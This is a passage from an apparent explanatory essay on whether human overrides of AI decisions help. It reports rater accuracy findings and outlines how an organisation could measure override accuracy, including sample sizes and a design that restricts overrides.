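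The same researchers found that their raters became better at checking facts without help, with accuracy rising from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds. Giving these practised raters the sentences on which the AI was unsure still produced better results than using either partner alone. But showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate on those sentences. So human judgement may remain useful in cases where AI advice does not help.

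### What would settle it

An organisation can find out whether overrides help by checking only the cases where people overrode the AI, since the team's answer is the same as the AI's in all the others. Independent experts could judge both answers in each case without knowing which came from the person and which from the AI.

For the user at the start of this section, 39% of overrides are correct. To distinguish that rate reliably from 50%, the experts would need to check about 150 overrides, which would come from around 2,000 decisions. (This assumes independent decisions, the usual 5% significance level, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.) A busy hospital department could collect that many decisions in months. It should weight the results by the harm of each kind of error and take the reviewers' time into account.

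A single count would answer the question only for one AI and one group of users. To learn what happens as AI improves, researchers would have to follow the same users as their organisation switches to a more accurate AI. The AI's errors would have to be as rare as they are in normal work, because extra errors would make review look more useful than it is. It would also help to let some users, chosen at random, override whenever they like, and let the others override only when they can point to a missing fact or an error that someone else can check.

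If overrides did more harm than good with each new AI, even under the stricter rule, that would be strong evidence that human review was no longer worthwhile. If free overrides did harm but restricted ones still helped, the organisation should keep its reviewers and limit what they can override. If reviewers made fewer bad overrides as the AI improved, while still catching its most harmful errors, there would be little reason to restrict overrides.
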